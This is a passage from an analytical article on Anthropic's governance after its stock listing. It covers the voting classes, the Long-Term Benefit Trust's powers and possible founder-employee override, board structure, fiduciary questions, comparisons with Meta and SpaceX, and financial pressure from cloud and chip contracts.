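thezvi writes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The new Class E stock makes this plausible. It has no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, so Anthropic must have created it for a few special decisions, and changing the Trust's powers is an obvious candidate. The prospectus cover confirms that the employees' votes apply only to "certain limited matters" but does not list them.

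The claim would be false under the 2025 charter's other route, which required 85% of the general votes. After the offering, the founders have about 61% of the general votes, the 50.1% plus about 11% from their personal shares. To reach 85%, they would need another 24 percentage points, or about three fifths of everyone else's Class A votes. Employees hold some of those shares, but the founders would almost certainly need outside investors too. If thezvi is right, Anthropic has replaced that rule with one that lets insiders act without the public. The claim is probably broadly correct, but the size of the employee majority and whether the board must also approve are unconfirmed.

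An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, not on their wealth. An employee who owns 50,000 shares and has pledged none would have few or no votes, while a colleague who has pledged 10,000 would have many. Anthropic therefore gives the most influence to people who have less to gain personally from a higher share price. Rijo explains that an employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E stock.

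These rules weaken the kind of financial motive that helped lead OpenAI's employees to side with Sam Altman in November 2023, when they stood to make money from a planned share sale. At Anthropic, the employees with the most votes would have promised much of such a gain to charity, and those who had left for a rival could not vote.

But loyalty to a chief executive does not depend on how much stock someone has given away. OpenAI's staff and leaders had no legal right to overturn their board, so they had to win by threatening to leave. An override that needs only founders and employees would give a similar alliance at Anthropic a lawful way to defeat the Trust. The trustees would have to consider this possibility before acting against a popular chief executive. Excluding outside investors from the decision does protect the Trust from shareholders who care only about profit.

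### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it and the employees' Class E stock disappear once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders then have all the general votes and elect the three ordinary directors. The Trust keeps its board majority because Class T has no expiry date.

If thezvi's account of the override is right, the Trust will be strongest at that point, because the founders and employees who could overrule it will have lost their special votes. Until then, the trustees can oversee the company only with the continued consent of those founders and employees.

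The Standard reports that Anthropic's directors will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, with one group up for election each year. On a board of seven, the groups would have two, two and three members. If the three ordinary seats fell in different groups, public shareholders could replace one director a year, and after three years they would have replaced three of the seven, still a minority. Most large American companies have given up staggered terms because they make boards slow to respond to shareholders. Anthropic adopted them partly for that effect, as a defence against takeovers by people who might misuse its technology.

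Staggered terms could also weaken the Trust, because Delaware's default rule is that such directors can be removed only for cause. Unless the charter makes an exception for Class T, the trustees could no longer dismiss a director who ignored a safety warning, and might have to wait up to three years to replace them. An exception seems likely, since the prospectus describes the Trust's power to remove directors without limiting it to the founders' time.

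Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust. If Class T passes to someone who is not committed to the company's mission, the directors must still follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose. This safeguard is modest, since only shareholders can enforce those provisions.

### Does the Trust or the founders' company owe duties to shareholders?

Who owes fiduciary duties depends on Delaware's 2025 definition of a controlling shareholder, which the Trust appears to fit. Nasdaq's "controlled company" label comes from a listing rule and does not decide the question, but Anthropic would find it awkward to argue in court that the Trust is not a controlling shareholder after telling Nasdaq that the Trust controls it.

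The founders' company also appears to qualify as a controller, since Class F carries 50.1% of the votes in general elections of directors. That majority may not be enough, because these elections fill only three of the seven board seats. But a holder with a third of the votes can also qualify if it has enough managerial authority, and two of the seven members of the founders' company are Anthropic's chief executive and president. No court has ruled on whether a company can have two controllers with different kinds of power.

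If the trustees replaced directors to stop a profitable release, they would face the same lawsuit risk as the charity in the worked example. Unlike the charity, they could argue in their defence that every buyer could read about the Trust's purpose in the prospectus. But the safe harbour that protects balancing decisions covers directors, and it is uncertain whether trustees who vote stock could rely on it.

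Controller status could give public shareholders a decisive vote that they lack on other matters. Suppose Anthropic buys a start-up that belongs to its founders. If the founders asked disinterested shareholders to approve the deal to protect it from a lawsuit, their own 50.1% would not count. They could instead get approval from a committee of disinterested directors. But if they wanted to buy out the public entirely, they would need both approvals for the same protection, so the outside shareholders could deny them that protection by voting no.

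### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Founders often keep control when they list a company. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms from investors, so this difference does not show that founder control raises returns.

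Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares give him control of Meta only while he keeps a substantial stake. If a founder owns all of a company's ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder needs about 9.1% of the stock for a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders together own about 13% of the company, so ten-vote shares would give them a majority today. After donating 80% of their stock, they would own about 2.5% and have only about 20% of the votes, whereas Class F lets them donate the stock without losing power.

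The founders' donations would separate their votes from financial risk, as Easterbrook and Fischel warned. A mistake that wiped $100 billion off Anthropic's value would cost the founders about $13 billion now, but about $2.5 billion after their donations. They would have less reason to chase profit at the public's expense, but also less reason to avoid expensive errors. Outsiders cannot assume that the first effect will be stronger, because that depends on whether the founders care more about the mission or about winning, which the stock class does not change.

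Anthropic's arrangement differs from Meta's and SpaceX's in two other ways. Seven people share power over general votes at Anthropic, whereas SpaceX's recent listing concentrated that power in Elon Musk (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). And neither Zuckerberg nor Musk faces an outside trust that elects most of the directors.

The same article gives Meta as an example of what can happen without such a check. For years, the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Outside shareholders could not have forced Zuckerberg to listen. Anthropic's outside shareholders would be just as powerless if four founders opposed them, but they could take their evidence to trustees who can change the board. This helps only if the trustees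 would use that power against the founders, which they have not publicly done.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that their control protects it from investors' short-term demands. It told buyers that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit reports that the company warned it may delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public purpose. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic also warned that the voting structure could hinder mergers, tender offers (bids made directly to shareholders) and attempts to remove directors.

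The main objection is that public shareholders supply the money but cannot decide anything important. Anthropic concedes this, writing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the result of a vote or an election of directors "regardless of how they vote". Investors agreed to this when they bought their shares, and they can sell. But the disclosure answers only the complaint that the arrangement is unfair to them. If the founders and the Trust both make a bad decision, investors who recognize the mistake have no vote that could correct it.

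A second objection is that the purpose for which Anthropic insulated itself, the "long term benefit of humanity", has no agreed measure. Investors can measure profit every quarter, but the board decides how to judge this benefit. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, think this gives the company wide leeway. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She also asked whether competition from Chinese models would make companies reconsider their restrictions.

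thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. A board could honestly conclude from this that stopping alone would hurt the mission. The voting structure would protect either that judgment or the opposite one from investors.

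#### Pressure from suppliers and lenders

Special stock does not exempt a company from paying its bills. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, so it has little immediate need to please investors. But the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic has about $450 billion in cloud computing commitments over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Under these contracts, Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

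Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, accepts notes (a form of debt) in place of rent, up to $42 billion in total. The interest rate on new notes is normally 9%, but 13% during what the contract calls a breach period.

If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a model for six months, no shareholder could outvote them. But Anthropic would still have to pay its computing bills, and it might lose some of Google's funding if it missed a revenue target. Amazon and Google therefore have leverage over Anthropic without general votes, much as Microsoft did over OpenAI in 2023.

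### Since trading began

On 27 November, eight days after the listing, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, used stock options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold the same number at about $90 to $92 each, according to his *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026). The sale brought in about $75 million. Rao had not sold shares in the offering, and he still held more than two million shares directly and options on millions more.

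The price was then 8% to 11% above the $83 that the first public buyers had paid, so investors had not paid less for the shares because of the company's unusual governance. The rise also slightly reduced the number of shares needed to sue over the balancing duty, to about 22,000, because the minimum holding for a listed company of this size was $2 million of stock. If a model delay had cut the price by a tenth, Rao would have received about $7.5 million less from that one day's sale, while the trustees would have lost nothing.
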